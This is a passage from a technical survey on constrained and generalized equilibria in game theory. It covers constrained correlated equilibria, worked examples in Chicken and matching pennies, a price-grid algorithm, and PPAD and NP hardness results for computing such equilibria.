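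$$(\phi_i \diamond z)(a_i, a_{-i}) = \sum_b \phi_i(b, a_i)\, z(b, a_{-i}).$$

The deviation is safe if player $i$'s expected costs under this new distribution are at most zero. Given a class $\Phi$ of deviations, a constrained Phi-equilibrium is a distribution $z$ that satisfies every player's constraints and from which no safe deviation in $\Phi$ is profitable. If $\Phi$ contains all deviations, $z$ is a constrained correlated equilibrium. If $\Phi$ contains only those that ignore the recommendation, $z$ is a constrained coarse correlated equilibrium.

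As in a generalized Nash equilibrium, a deviation has to respect only the constraints of the player who deviates. The 2023 conference version required the distribution after a deviation to satisfy every player's constraints. Bernasconi and colleagues corrected this in 2024, after Denizalp Goktas pointed out the mistake, and say that their results already used the correct definition. The two definitions agree for shared constraints but not for player-specific ones. If only player 2 has to avoid mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the uncorrected definition would stop player 1 from defecting against a defector, because that would break player 2's constraint.

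Players must also be able to randomise their deviations, as in capped matching pennies, because a deviation can be unsafe if a player always uses it but safe if they use it only sometimes. In Chicken, this changes the results considerably.

### Chicken with a floor on total payoff

Boufous and colleagues impose a shared constraint on Chicken that the expected total payoff must stay above a floor. They allow only deterministic deviations.

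With a floor of 12, the best equal payoff rises from 7.14 to 7.70. The mediator recommends mutual peace about 80% of the time and each unequal outcome about 10% of the time. A player who hears "peaceful" would like to be aggressive, but doing so every time would reduce the total to about 11.7, which is below the floor.

The figure of 7.70 comes from a deviation that changes two responses at once. A player could be aggressive when told to be peaceful and peaceful when told to be aggressive. The second change lowers the player's payoff but raises the total. If each unequal outcome had a probability below 10%, the two changes together would keep the total above 12 and would be profitable. Checking one recommendation at a time is enough for an ordinary correlated equilibrium, but not when there are constraints, because one change can make another feasible.

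With a floor of 14 on the total payoff, mutual peace, which gives each player 8, becomes an equilibrium because a switch to aggression would lower the total to 13. With a floor of 15, no ordinary correlated equilibrium meets the constraint, since their totals never exceed 14.29. In every constrained equilibrium, some player would therefore gain from a deviation that the floor forbids.

Most of these gains disappear if players can randomise their deviations. Under the floor of 14, a player can respond to mutual peace by being aggressive two thirds of the time, which lowers the total to exactly 14 and raises the player's own payoff from 8 to 9.33. The equilibrium worth 7.70 fails for the same reason. Whenever a constraint has slack, a player can use any profitable deviation with a small enough probability to remain feasible. A distribution outside the unconstrained polytope can therefore be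 an equilibrium only if a constraint binds. With a floor of 12 or 14, its total would equal the floor, which is below the 14.29 available without one.

A floor of 15 on the total payoff does help, even against randomised deviations. Suppose the mediator recommends mutual peace with probability $\tfrac23$ and each unequal outcome with probability $\tfrac16$, so that each player expects 7.5 and the expected total is exactly 15. A player told to be peaceful would gain 1 on average by being aggressive, but would lower the total by 5. To keep the total at 15, the player would sometimes have to be peaceful when told to be aggressive. Each such switch raises the total by 3 but lowers the player's own payoff by 2, so making up the 5 would lower that payoff by $\tfrac{10}{3}$, more than the 1 gained.

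Boufous and colleagues themselves prove that letting players randomise adds no new equilibrium distributions, and they give an example in which it removes one.

### Signals and existence

A mediator could send signals other than recommended actions. In general, a correlation device is a random event, and each player observes some part of it. A canonical device tells each player only which action to play. Aumann showed that canonical devices can produce every correlated equilibrium distribution, and Boufous and colleagues prove that this remains true when the constraints restrict only the distribution of outcomes.

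This is because replacing each signal with the action the player takes in response to it gives players no new information, and so no new deviations. Each deviation they still have leads to the same distribution of outcomes as before, so it is feasible in the new game exactly when it was feasible in the old one.

The argument doesn't cover rules about the signals themselves. A law that drivers must go on green and wait on red forbids the opposite convention, although both conventions produce the same distribution of outcomes.

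A game can have a correlated equilibrium even when it has no equilibrium in independent strategies. The game with three users and two servers, where no server can take all three users, has no equilibrium even in mixed strategies. Suppose a mediator picks each of the six permitted assignments with equal probability. Any user who disobeys, even occasionally, will sometimes put all three users on one server. So no user has a feasible deviation, and the distribution is a constrained correlated equilibrium.

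Bernasconi and colleagues prove that constrained Phi-equilibria exist under a form of the Slater condition, which requires some fixed $\rho > 0$ such that, for every $z$, each player has a deviation that brings its expected costs down to at most $-\rho$. A generalized Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies then exists, and it is also a constrained Phi-equilibrium for every $\Phi$. This is because the recommendations are independent, so a player learns nothing about the others from its own recommendation, and any deviation amounts to choosing a different mixed strategy.

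Boufous and colleagues drop the strict margin and state that a constrained correlated equilibrium exists whenever the set of permitted distributions is nonempty, compact and convex. Convexity matters because, if players must settle on a single outcome, a game without a pure equilibrium has no constrained equilibrium. Their proof, like one of Nash's, moves a distribution towards the profitable feasible deviations and applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which requires this movement to be continuous. The proof has a gap because a profitable deviation can become infeasible as the distribution changes, which makes the movement discontinuous.

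A strict margin is necessary for exact equilibria under player-specific constraints, although *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* cites this theorem as removing the need for one. The earlier game shows this even if both players may choose only 0 or 1. In that game, player 1 wants to match player 2. Player 2 can always safely play 0, but wants to play 1 and may not do so when player 1 does.

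Adding a mediator doesn't create an equilibrium. The players can never both play 1, so player 1 would always disobey a recommendation to play 1. Player 1 must therefore always play 0, and the earlier argument rules out an equilibrium in that case. The complexity paper's results avoid this problem because they allow small violations of the constraints, which restores the margin.

### Two equilibria whose midpoint is not one

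Without constraints, a mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. Bernasconi and colleagues show that coupled costs destroy this property even in a game with two players and two actions each. Player 1 gets 0 whatever happens. The table gives player 2's payoff and a cost that both players must keep at or below zero on average:

| | Player 2 plays Left | Player 2 plays Right |
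|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays Up** | payoff 0, cost −½ | payoff 1, cost 1 |
| **Player 1 plays Down** | payoff 0, cost −1 | payoff 0, cost −1 |

In one equilibrium, player 1 always plays Up and player 2 plays Right a third of the time. The expected cost is zero, so player 2 cannot play Right any more often, and its payoff is $\tfrac13$. In another, player 1 always plays Down and player 2 always plays Left. The cost is then far below its limit, but player 2 gains nothing by playing Right because it gets 0 either way.

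Suppose the mediator tosses a fair coin to decide which equilibrium to use, and doesn't announce the result. Player 2's expected payoff from obeying is $\tfrac16$. If it ignores the mediator and always plays Right, it gets 1 whenever player 1 plays Up, so its expected payoff is $\tfrac12$. The expected cost is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-1) = 0$, so this deviation is safe. Under the mixture, the slack when player 1 plays Down offsets the cost of playing Right when player 1 plays Up.

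### A search over prices

The equilibria of this game don't form a convex set, so a single linear programme cannot describe them. Bernasconi and colleagues get around this by penalising violations of each player's constraints.

For a fixed $z$, finding player $i$'s best safe deviation is a linear programme. By duality,

$$\max_{\text{safe } \phi_i} u_i(\phi_i \diamond z) \;=\; \min_{\eta_i \ge 0}\ \max_{\phi_i \in \Phi_i} \big[\, u_i(\phi_i \diamond z) - \eta_i \cdot c_i(\phi_i \diamond z) \,\big].$$

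On the right, player $i$ may use any deviation in $\Phi_i$, safe or not, but pays the prices $\eta_i$ for its costs and receives a rebate when they are negative. A distribution $z$ that satisfies everyone's constraints is therefore an equilibrium exactly when each player has some prices $\eta_i$ with

$$u_i(z) \ge u_i(\phi_i \diamond z) - \eta_i \cdot c_i(\phi_i \diamond z) \quad \text{for every } \phi_i \in \Phi_i.$$

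For fixed prices, these conditions are linear in $z$, so the equilibria they support form a convex set. But different equilibria may need different prices, and the union of these convex sets may not be convex. In the example, the equilibrium with Up requires a price of $\tfrac23$ for player 2, and the one with Down requires a price of zero. No price supports their midpoint, because always playing Right has an expected cost of zero there, so it yields $\tfrac12$ at any price.

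If $\Phi$ contains all deviations, it includes obeying, so the condition forces the multiplier on any slack constraint to be zero. A constrained correlated equilibrium is thus an ordinary correlated equilibrium of a game with payoffs $u_i - \eta_i \cdot c_i$. In Chicken with a floor of 15 on the total payoff, a multiplier of 0.2 is enough. A player who is told to play "peaceful" gains 1 by being aggressive but lowers the total by 5, so the penalty of $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ cancels the gain.

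To find the equilibrium that does best on some linear objective, such as total payoff, one could solve a linear programme for every combination of prices. There are infinitely many combinations, but an approximate answer requires only finitely many. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and costs between $-1$ and 1. A player's prices never need to add up to more than $1/\rho$, because a deviation with costs of $-\rho$ would then earn a rebate larger than any payoff. And if a player has $m$ constraints, changing each price by at most $\tau$ changes the value of a deviation by at most $m\tau$. The algorithm is as follows:

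1. Set $\tau = \epsilon/m$, and list all price vectors whose entries are multiples of $\tau$ and add up to at most $1/\rho$.
2. For every way of assigning one of these vectors to each player, find the distribution $z$ that maximises the objective, subject to everyone's constraints and to the price conditions relaxed by $\epsilon$.
3. Return the best distribution found.

The result is an epsilon-equilibrium that does at least as well on the objective as the best exact equilibrium. If $\Phi$ has very many corners, the ellipsoid method can solve each linear programme without listing them all, as it did for own-strategy constraints.

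The number of price vectors for each player is at most

$$\binom{\lfloor 1/(\tau\rho) \rfloor + m}{m}.$$

With a Slater margin $\rho$ of $\tfrac12$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the algorithm needs 21 grid points for a player with one constraint and 96,560,646 for a player with five. It tries every combination of the players' grid points, so in a two-player game it solves 441 linear programmes if each player has one constraint and about $9 \times 10^{15}$ if each has five.

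For a fixed number of players and constraints, the running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in $1/\epsilon$. The number of players is fixed because the payoff table grows exponentially with it.

For games with many constraints, Bernasconi and colleagues give a different bound. Any price vector within the limit is an average of simple vectors, each of which either puts the whole $1/\rho$ on one constraint or is zero. Averaging a random sample of these simple vectors gives prices that work almost as well against every deviation. The sample size needs to grow only with $\log s$, where $s$ is the number of actions per player, so it is enough to try all averages of that many simple vectors.

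For fixed $\epsilon$ and $\rho$, this makes the running time quasi-polynomial, meaning the exponent grows with the logarithm of the input size. If the number of actions is also fixed, the time is polynomial. The result shows how the difficulty grows, but the constants are too large for the method to be practical. With $\rho = \tfrac12$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and only two actions, the bound requires a sample of more than 2,000 vectors.

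Much faster algorithms are unlikely in general, because finding even one approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete. The complexity paper also shows that, under a standard hypothesis about PPAD, the quasi-polynomial running time is close to the best possible.

### When safe deviations do not depend on the others

If the set of safe deviations is the same for every $z$, prices are unnecessary. Each safe deviation adds one linear condition on $z$, $u_i(z) \ge u_i(\phi_i \diamond z)$, so the equilibria again form a convex set, and a linear programme can find the best one exactly.

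This holds for coarse correlated equilibrium when each player's costs depend only on its own actions. A coarse deviation replaces the player's behaviour with a single mixed strategy, whose expected cost does not depend on what the mediator had planned.

It doesn't hold for correlated equilibrium, even with the same costs. The game with Up and Down gives a counterexample if we replace the cost with a rule that player 2 may play Right at most half the time. In one equilibrium, player 1 plays Up and player 2 mixes evenly. In another, player 1 plays Down and player 2 plays Left. If the mediator mixes the two equally, player 2 gets $\tfrac14$ and is told "Left" three quarters of the time. By playing Right on a third of those occasions, it reaches its limit on Right and raises its payoff to $\tfrac13$. The best coarse deviation plays Right half the time regardless of the recommendation and yields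 only $\tfrac14$, so the mixture is a coarse equilibrium but not a correlated one.

When the safe deviations are fixed, players can also reach an equilibrium by learning independently. In each round, player $i$'s learning algorithm chooses a safe deviation $\phi_i$, and the player uses a mixed strategy that $\phi_i$ leaves unchanged (at least one always exists). The algorithm then receives the payoff that each safe deviation would have earned against the others' strategies in that round.

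A player's regret is the total payoff of the best fixed safe deviation over all $T$ rounds, minus the total payoff of the deviations the algorithm chose. Standard algorithms keep regret to order $\sqrt T$. Each chosen deviation leaves the player's strategy unchanged, so its payoff equals what the player earned.

Suppose a mediator picks one of the $T$ rounds at random and draws recommendations from the strategies used in it. A player can gain at most its regret divided by $T$ from a safe deviation, so the distribution of recommendations is an $\epsilon$-equilibrium with $\epsilon = O(1/\sqrt T)$. Ignoring constants, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 takes about 10,000 rounds. For coarse equilibrium, each player only has to run an ordinary learning algorithm over the mixed strategies that satisfy its own constraints, so no round violates them.

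The averaging step fails when costs are coupled. If play alternated between the two equilibria of the original game with Up and Down, no player would have a profitable safe deviation in any single round, yet player 2 could gain $\tfrac13$ against the average. Bernasconi and colleagues make this objection to an earlier algorithm for Markov games, in which players' actions also affect a changing state. They object because the algorithm's guarantee holds only on average over several distributions, not for the average distribution.

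## Why coupled constraints make equilibria hard to compute

Even without constraints, nobody knows an efficient way to compute a Nash equilibrium in general. But a linear programme solves any zero-sum game with finitely many actions, and another finds a correlated equilibrium of any game whose payoff table is small enough to write down. With coupled constraints, both methods can fail.

### Finding an equilibrium and finding the best one

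An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at most like a fixed power of the input size. For most of the problems below, nobody can prove that no efficient algorithm exists. Researchers instead use reductions to show that an efficient algorithm for one problem would also efficiently solve a class of problems for which people have long failed to find efficient algorithms.

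The best-known class is NP, which contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP. The standard example is satisfiability, where the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "A or not B or C", holds. Some lists have no solution, and much of the difficulty is in telling whether a given list has one.

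When a theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, and a proposed equilibrium is quick to check, finding one can't be NP-hard unless every unsatisfiable list of clauses has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, which most researchers doubt. Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in 1994 for problems of this kind. Its model problem uses a huge directed graph in which each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. Two short programs compute the nodes before and after any given node. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end. One must exist, but if each node's name has $n$ bits, the line can have up to $2^n$ nodes, and following it may take about that many steps.

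PPAD contains every problem that reduces to this one. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in the class, and a PPAD-complete problem is also in the class. Approximating a fixed point of a continuous function is PPAD-complete, and so is computing a Nash equilibrium, even with two players.

An equilibrium is guaranteed to exist, but one with a total payoff above a given threshold, such as 10, may not exist. Finding the best Nash equilibrium, such as the one with the highest total payoff, is NP-hard even without constraints. In an ordinary payoff table, however, a linear programme finds the best correlated equilibrium as easily as any other.

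An unconstrained game is a special case of a constrained one, so computing a generalized Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard. To see what difficulty constraints add, we have to look at games that are easy to solve without them.

### Zero-sum games without a value

Goktas and Greenwald (2021), in *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, give a small zero-sum game in which the minimax theorem fails. Player 1 chooses $x$ and player 2 chooses $y$, both between $-1$ and 1. Player 1 wants to minimise, and player 2 to maximise,

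$$f(x,y) = x^2 + y + 1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + y \le 0.$$

If player 1 moves first, player 2 answers with $y = -x$. The payoff is then $x^2 - x + 1$, which player 1 can lower to $\tfrac34$ by choosing $x = \tfrac12$. If player 2 moves first and chooses $y \ge 0$, player 1's best answer is $x = -y$. The payoff is then $y^2 + y + 1$, which player 2 can raise to 3 by choosing $y = 1$.

In an ordinary zero-sum game, moving first never helps, because the opponent can respond to the choice. Here both players prefer to move first, because the first choice limits what the other player can do.

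When the players move simultaneously, the generalized Nash equilibria are the profiles $(-t, t)$ for every $t$ from 0 to 1. Player 2 would like a larger $y$ and player 1 would like an $x$ closer to zero, but the constraint prevents both changes. The payoff at these equilibria is $t^2 + t + 1$, which ranges from 1 to 3, so the game has no single value.

The equilibrium strategies aren't interchangeable either. In an ordinary zero-sum game, player 1's strategy from one equilibrium and player 2's from another also form an equilibrium. Here, combining $x = 0$ from $(0,0)$ with $y = 1$ from $(-1,1)$ violates the constraint.

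Goktas and Greenwald therefore prefer to treat such problems as sequential games, in which one player commits first. Their gradient methods solve a large class of these games in polynomial time. The sequential solution need not be a generalized Nash equilibrium. In this game the solution is $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, but if player 2 stays at $-\tfrac12$, player 1 would rather switch to 0.

Although the game has no value, one of its generalized Nash equilibria is easy to compute. The multipliers on the shared constraint are $2t$ for player 1 and 1 for player 2, so the variational equilibrium, where these are equal, is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, with a payoff of $\tfrac74$. More generally, if the payoff is convex in the minimising player's strategy and concave in the maximising player's, the vector field $F$ in the variational inequality is monotone, meaning that $(F(x)-F(y))^\top(x-y)$ is never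 negative. Known algorithms solve monotone variational inequalities over a fixed convex set in polynomial time. So a zero-sum game with a convex shared constraint can have no value and still be easy to solve, provided that any equilibrium is acceptable.

### Zero-sum games with player-specific constraints

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) prove in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* that computing an approximate equilibrium of a zero-sum game is PPAD-hard when the coupled constraints are player-specific, even if the constraints are linear and the payoff is bilinear (linear in each player's strategy separately).

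The proof starts from polymatrix games. In these, the players are the nodes of a network, and each plays a two-player game with every neighbour, using the same mixed strategy in all of them. Suppose everyone has two actions, and let $z_i$ be the probability that player $i$ uses the first. Each player's cost is a sum over its neighbours, so the rate at which player $i$'s cost rises with $z_i$ is a linear function of the neighbours' probabilities, plus a constant. Writing these rates for all $d$ players as a vector $Dz + c$, a profile $z$ is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

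$$(Dz + c)^\top (z' - z) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } z' \in [0,1]^d.$$

Finding such a $z$ is PPAD-hard, even if the answer may be off by some fixed amount. Bernasconi and colleagues hide this problem inside a zero-sum game between two new players. One chooses $z$ in $[0,1]^d$ to minimise $z^\top(Dw + c)$. The other chooses $w$ in $[0,1]^d$ to maximise it, but must satisfy the constraint $w = z$. The argument then takes three steps:

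1. The second player has only one feasible strategy, which is to copy $z$, so $w = z$ in every equilibrium.
2. The first player has no constraint and takes $w$ as given. It has no profitable deviation exactly when $(Dw+c)^\top(z'-z) \ge 0$ for every $z'$.
3. Replacing $w$ with $z$ gives the condition for a Nash equilibrium of the polymatrix game.

For example, suppose the original players are two drivers who each choose a side of the road and want to choose the same one. If $z_i$ is the probability that driver $i$ keeps right, we can let driver 1's cost rise with $z_1$ at the rate $\tfrac12 - z_2$, and driver 2's with $z_2$ at the rate $\tfrac12 - z_1$. The zero-sum game then has the payoff

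$$z_1(\tfrac12 - w_2) + z_2(\tfrac12 - w_1).$$

The game has three equilibria: both drivers keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random. The payoff is $-1$ if both keep right and 0 in the other two equilibria. Without the constraint, the game would have a single value, which a linear programme would find.

The difficulty depends on which players the constraint applies to. The constraint itself is easy to satisfy, since any pair with $w = z$ does so. If it applied to both players, neither could change strategy alone, and every pair with $w = z$ would be an equilibrium.

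Hardness proofs for general games often use payoffs that reward one player for imitating another. This doesn't work in a zero-sum game, because the imitator's gain is the other player's loss, so the other player tries to avoid being imitated. A constraint can force imitation without rewarding it. The proof also shows that quasi-variational inequalities are PPAD-hard even when $F$ is monotone and the constraints are linear, although the corresponding variational inequality is easy to solve.

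### Zero-sum games with non-convex payoffs

If the payoff isn't convex for the minimising player, researchers usually settle for a local equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by a feasible move of length at most $\delta$. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that finding one is PPAD-hard under a shared convex constraint. The 2024 paper by Bernasconi and colleagues gives a much simpler proof that needs only a payoff quadratic in $x$ and linear in $y$:

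$$f(x,y) = (x-y)^\top F(x), \qquad |x_i - y_i| \le \Delta \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $F(x) = Dx + c$ is the vector from the polymatrix game, and $\Delta$ is small. Because the constraint keeps $x$ and $y$ close together, the gradient of $f$ is almost exactly $F(x)$ in $x$ and $-F(x)$ in $y$. Player 1 minimises and player 2 maximises, so both gain by moving in the direction $-F(x)$. If the constraint stops one player from moving a coordinate up or down, the other can still move the same coordinate that way. So if neither can gain, $x$ is close to an equilibrium of the polymatrix game.

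The new proof also covers much shorter moves. If $G$ bounds the slope of the payoff, the problem is trivial when $\delta$ is at most $\epsilon/G$, because no permitted move can gain more than $\epsilon$. The 2021 proof applies only when $\delta$ is about $d^{30}$ times this threshold, while the 2024 proof requires only about $\sqrt d$ times. With $d = 100$ coordinates, the factor drops from $10^{60}$ to 10, ignoring constants.

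Both proofs use the constraint to keep $x$ and $y$ close together, which left open whether the problem is hard without a coupled constraint. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) shows that it is hard if the payoff is neither convex in $x$ nor concave in $y$. The proof constructs a game that contains two PPAD-hard problems. At an equilibrium, $x$ and $y$ solve a problem about logic circuits if they are far apart wherever the construction requires it, and a linear variational inequality like the one above if they come too close anywhere.

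*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound that doesn't depend on any conjecture about PPAD. It applies to algorithms that can access the payoff only by querying its value and gradient at points they choose. These algorithms need a number of queries that grows exponentially with $d$, even if $\epsilon$ shrinks only like a power of $1/d$.

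So coupling isn't the cause of the difficulty when the payoff is non-convex in $x$ and non-concave in $y$. It does matter when the payoff is non-convex in $x$ but concave in $y$. According to the query paper, the number of queries needed to find a local solution then grows polynomially with $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ if the strategy sets are independent, but exponentially if the players share a constraint.

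### Why correlation stops helping

In an ordinary payoff table, correlated equilibrium is easier to compute than Nash equilibrium because the joint distribution $z$ doesn't have to be a product of independent strategies. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* shows that linear constraints on expected cost can have the same effect as independence.

The idea works even with two players. Let $B$ be a square matrix of player 1's payoffs, with player 1's actions as rows, and let player 2's payoffs be $-B$. Player 1 is unconstrained, but player 2 must play each action with the same overall probability as player 1, which is a linear constraint on $z$. Let $h$ be the vector of these common probabilities.

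In a constrained coarse correlated equilibrium, player 1 could ignore the mediator and play any mixed strategy $y$, so

$$u_1(z) \ge y^\top B h.$$

Player 2 could ignore the mediator too, but its only safe choice is $h$, so

$$-u_1(z) \ge -h^\top B h.$$

When we add the two inequalities, $u_1(z)$ cancels, and with it the only term that depends on how the players' actions are correlated. What remains is

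$$h^\top B h \ge y^\top B h \quad \text{for every mixed strategy } y.$$

So $h$ is a best response to itself, and $(h, h)$ is a Nash equilibrium of the symmetric game in which each player has the payoff matrix $B$. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard because any two-player game can be embedded in a symmetric one.

In matching pennies, the row player wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ. Suppose, for example, that the column player must show Heads with the same probability as the row player. The game then has three equilibria, in which both players always show Heads, both always show Tails, or both mix evenly. These are also the symmetric Nash equilibria of a different game, in which both players want the coins to match.

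Mixing the first two equilibria doesn't give another equilibrium. If the mediator tosses a coin and tells both players to show Heads or both to show Tails, the column player loses every round. The column player could instead ignore the mediator and toss its own coin. It would still show Heads half the time, so this deviation is safe, and it would win half the rounds.

The full proof applies this idea to polymatrix games and splits each player into a left and a right copy. Each right copy plays the original game against the left copies of its neighbours, and the left copies lose whatever the right copies win, so the two teams' payoffs sum to zero. Each left copy must use every action with the same overall probability as the matching right copy.

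To make the left and right copies use an action with equal probability, the proof gives the left copy a cost of 1 when only it uses the action and $-1$ when only the right copy does. The expected cost is the difference between the two probabilities. Constraining both this cost and its negative forces the difference to be zero, so a player with $k$ actions needs $2k$ constraints. Adding up all the players' equilibrium conditions leaves one inequality about the common probabilities. When only one player deviates from these probabilities, the inequality becomes that player's Nash condition in the original game.

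The paper concludes that computing a constrained Phi-equilibrium is PPAD-complete. The theorem assumes that every player has a safe deviation at every joint distribution, though that deviation may leave no slack in the cost limits. It allows players to gain up to $\epsilon$ by deviating and expected costs to exceed their limits by up to $\nu$. The proof uses only coarse deviations, so it also covers correlated equilibrium, which must withstand those deviations and others.

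The problem is PPAD-hard both for two players who can have many actions and for many players who each have a fixed number of actions and constraints. In both cases, the proof needs the tolerances to shrink as the game grows. For a network of 100 original players with two actions and three neighbours each, recovering a Nash equilibrium with error 0.1 requires an $\epsilon$ of 0.00025 and a $\nu$ of about 0.00008. Whether many-player games of this kind remain hard at a fixed $\epsilon$ is an open question.

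For a fixed number of players and a fixed $\epsilon$, the paper gives a different lower bound. It assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, which says that finding the other end of the line takes exponential time. With $k$ actions per player, computing an equilibrium then takes at least about

$$k^{(\log k)^{1-o(1)}}$$

steps, where $o(1)$ is a term that vanishes as $k$ grows. This is more than any fixed power of $k$ but far less than an exponential.

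The price-grid algorithm of the previous section runs in about $k^{\log k}$ time only if the Slater margin stays fixed. In the hard games, each left copy must match its right copy to within a tolerance that shrinks as $k$ grows, so the margin is at most that tolerance. The paper calls the algorithm tight because of its running time, but games with a fixed margin could still have a faster algorithm.

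### Correlated equilibrium in larger strategy sets

Even without coupled constraints, correlation makes equilibria easier to compute only in some kinds of game. The linear programme requires a list of each player's pure strategies, which can be far longer than the description of the game. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) covers games in which each player chooses a point from a convex set and may respond to each recommended point differently. It proves that computing an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players who each choose from $[0,1]^d$ and have payoffs quadratic in their own strategy.

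This result concerns distributions that the algorithm can output as a list of polynomially many profiles. For any limit $d^C$ on the length of the list, there is a power $c$ for which accuracy $d^{-c}$ is hard to achieve.

Their results also apply to constraints on each player's own strategy, because the convex sets can be polytopes defined by linear inequalities. When each player's payoff is linear in its own strategy, finding a correlated equilibrium on such sets is PPAD-hard at exponentially fine accuracy. At polynomial accuracy, the hardness proof relies on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which OpenAI recently announced it had proved. Ordinary learning algorithms can still find coarse correlated equilibria efficiently in these games.

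### The best equilibrium and the first feasible point

Finding the best constrained Phi-equilibrium is even harder. Even in a small game, constraints can force a mediator to make the yes-or-no choices that make satisfiability difficult.

A list of clauses with $n$ variables can be written as linear constraints on the probabilities of player 1's actions. For each variable $i$, player 1 has two actions, True$_i$ and False$_i$, whose probabilities must add up to $1/n$. Each clause adds another constraint. For instance, "A or not B or C" requires the probabilities of True$_A$, False$_B$ and True$_C$ to add up to at least $1/n$. These constraints alone are easy to satisfy, because the mediator can split each variable's probability evenly between True and False.

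Player 2's incentives rule out such splits. Player 1's payoff is always 0. Player 2 can either wait, for a payoff of 0, or bet on a variable $i$, for a payoff of 1 if player 1 plays True$_i$ and 0 otherwise. For each variable $i$, another constraint caps the probability of winning a bet on $i$ at the probability of False$_i$.

Suppose the mediator always tells player 2 to wait. If True$_i$ and False$_i$ both have positive probability, player 2 can profit by sometimes betting on $i$, and this satisfies the constraint if the probability of betting is small enough. If False$_i$ has probability zero, any bet on $i$ would break the constraint, and if True$_i$ has probability zero, the bet never wins. So the distribution is an equilibrium exactly when every variable is entirely true or false, which gives a solution to the clauses. An algorithm that finds the equilibrium with the lowest payoff for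 player 2 would therefore solve satisfiability, even though all the constraints in this game are shared.

In their paper on constrained Phi-equilibria, Bernasconi and colleagues prove a stronger result about approximation. Unless P = NP, for any fraction $\alpha > 0$, no efficient algorithm can always find an approximate equilibrium that achieves at least $\alpha$ times the best value of a given linear objective. Here, an equilibrium is approximate if no player can gain more than $(\alpha/s)^2$ by deviating, where $s$ is the number of actions each player has. The theorem is consistent with their price-grid algorithm because both the number of constraints and the number of actions can grow in the hard games.

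With a mediator, finding a distribution that satisfies the constraints is at least easy, because expected costs are linear in $z$. When players randomise independently, the probability of an outcome is a product, so the constraints become bilinear and even feasibility can be hard. Suppose player 1 chooses $x$ and player 2 chooses $y$, both in $[0,1]^n$, subject to

$$x_i = y_i, \qquad x_i(1-y_i) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

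The two conditions together make every $x_i$ either 0 or 1. If we write the clauses as linear constraints on $x$, a feasible profile exists exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses. Finding a feasible profile is therefore NP-hard, even if we ignore payoffs.

In this example, a player may have no feasible response to the other's choice. Suppose instead that every player always has a feasible response, and that the feasible sets are convex and satisfy Kakutani's continuity condition. A feasible profile then exists, but it can still be PPAD-hard to find. For instance, suppose player 1 must copy player 2, and player 2 must play $F(x)$, where $x$ is player 1's choice and $F$ is a continuous function. The feasible profiles then correspond to the fixed points of $F$.

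### When generalized Nash equilibrium is no harder than Nash

The hardness results leave open whether coupled constraints could make an approximate generalized Nash equilibrium even harder to find than an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In their 2024 paper, Bernasconi and colleagues show that the problem stays in PPAD under these conditions:

- Each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy, and neither the payoff nor its gradient changes too abruptly.
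- Each player's feasible set is a polytope $A_i(x_{-i})\,x_i \le b_i(x_{-i})$, whose coefficients also change at a limited rate as the others change their strategies.
- Every player has a feasible strategy whatever the others choose.
- The solution may miss optimality by a small $\epsilon$ and violate the constraints by a small $\nu$.

The slack $\nu$ can be exponentially small, but without it there may be no solution. The earlier game with the constraint $x_1x_2 \le 0$ on player 2 satisfies the first three conditions and has no equilibrium.

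Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues had earlier obtained exact solutions, without slack, for a narrower class of games in which the others' choices affect the limits $b_i$ but not the coefficients $A_i$. The boundaries of a player's feasible set can then shift but not tilt, so the set can't suddenly expand as it does in the game with no equilibrium.

The table summarizes the results. "Polynomial" means an efficient algorithm exists. The results in the first row hold when payoffs are concave in each player's own strategy, and the last entry in that row also requires the other conditions listed above. The rows on correlated equilibria cover games with a fixed number of players and an explicit payoff table.

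| What to find | Own-strategy constraints or none | Convex shared constraints | Player-specific constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approximate Nash or generalized Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| The same in a zero-sum game with a convex-concave payoff | Polynomial | Polynomial, through the variational equilibrium | PPAD-complete |
| A local equilibrium of a zero-sum game, payoff non-convex in $x$ and concave in $y$ | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
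| A local equilibrium of a zero-sum game, payoff non-convex in $x$ and non-concave in $y$ | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
| Some coarse correlated equilibrium | Polynomial | Not settled by the copying proof, which needs one player to be free | PPAD-complete |
| The best coarse correlated equilibrium | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard, even within a constant factor |
| A feasible profile of independent strategies | Polynomial if the constraints are linear | Polynomial | NP-hard if the constraints are bilinear |

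## Algorithms for shared convex constraints

Finding a generalized Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general, but in a jointly convex game, any solution to the variational inequality over the set $C$ of permitted profiles is an equilibrium. Because $C$ stays fixed while the strategies change, standard methods for variational inequalities apply directly.

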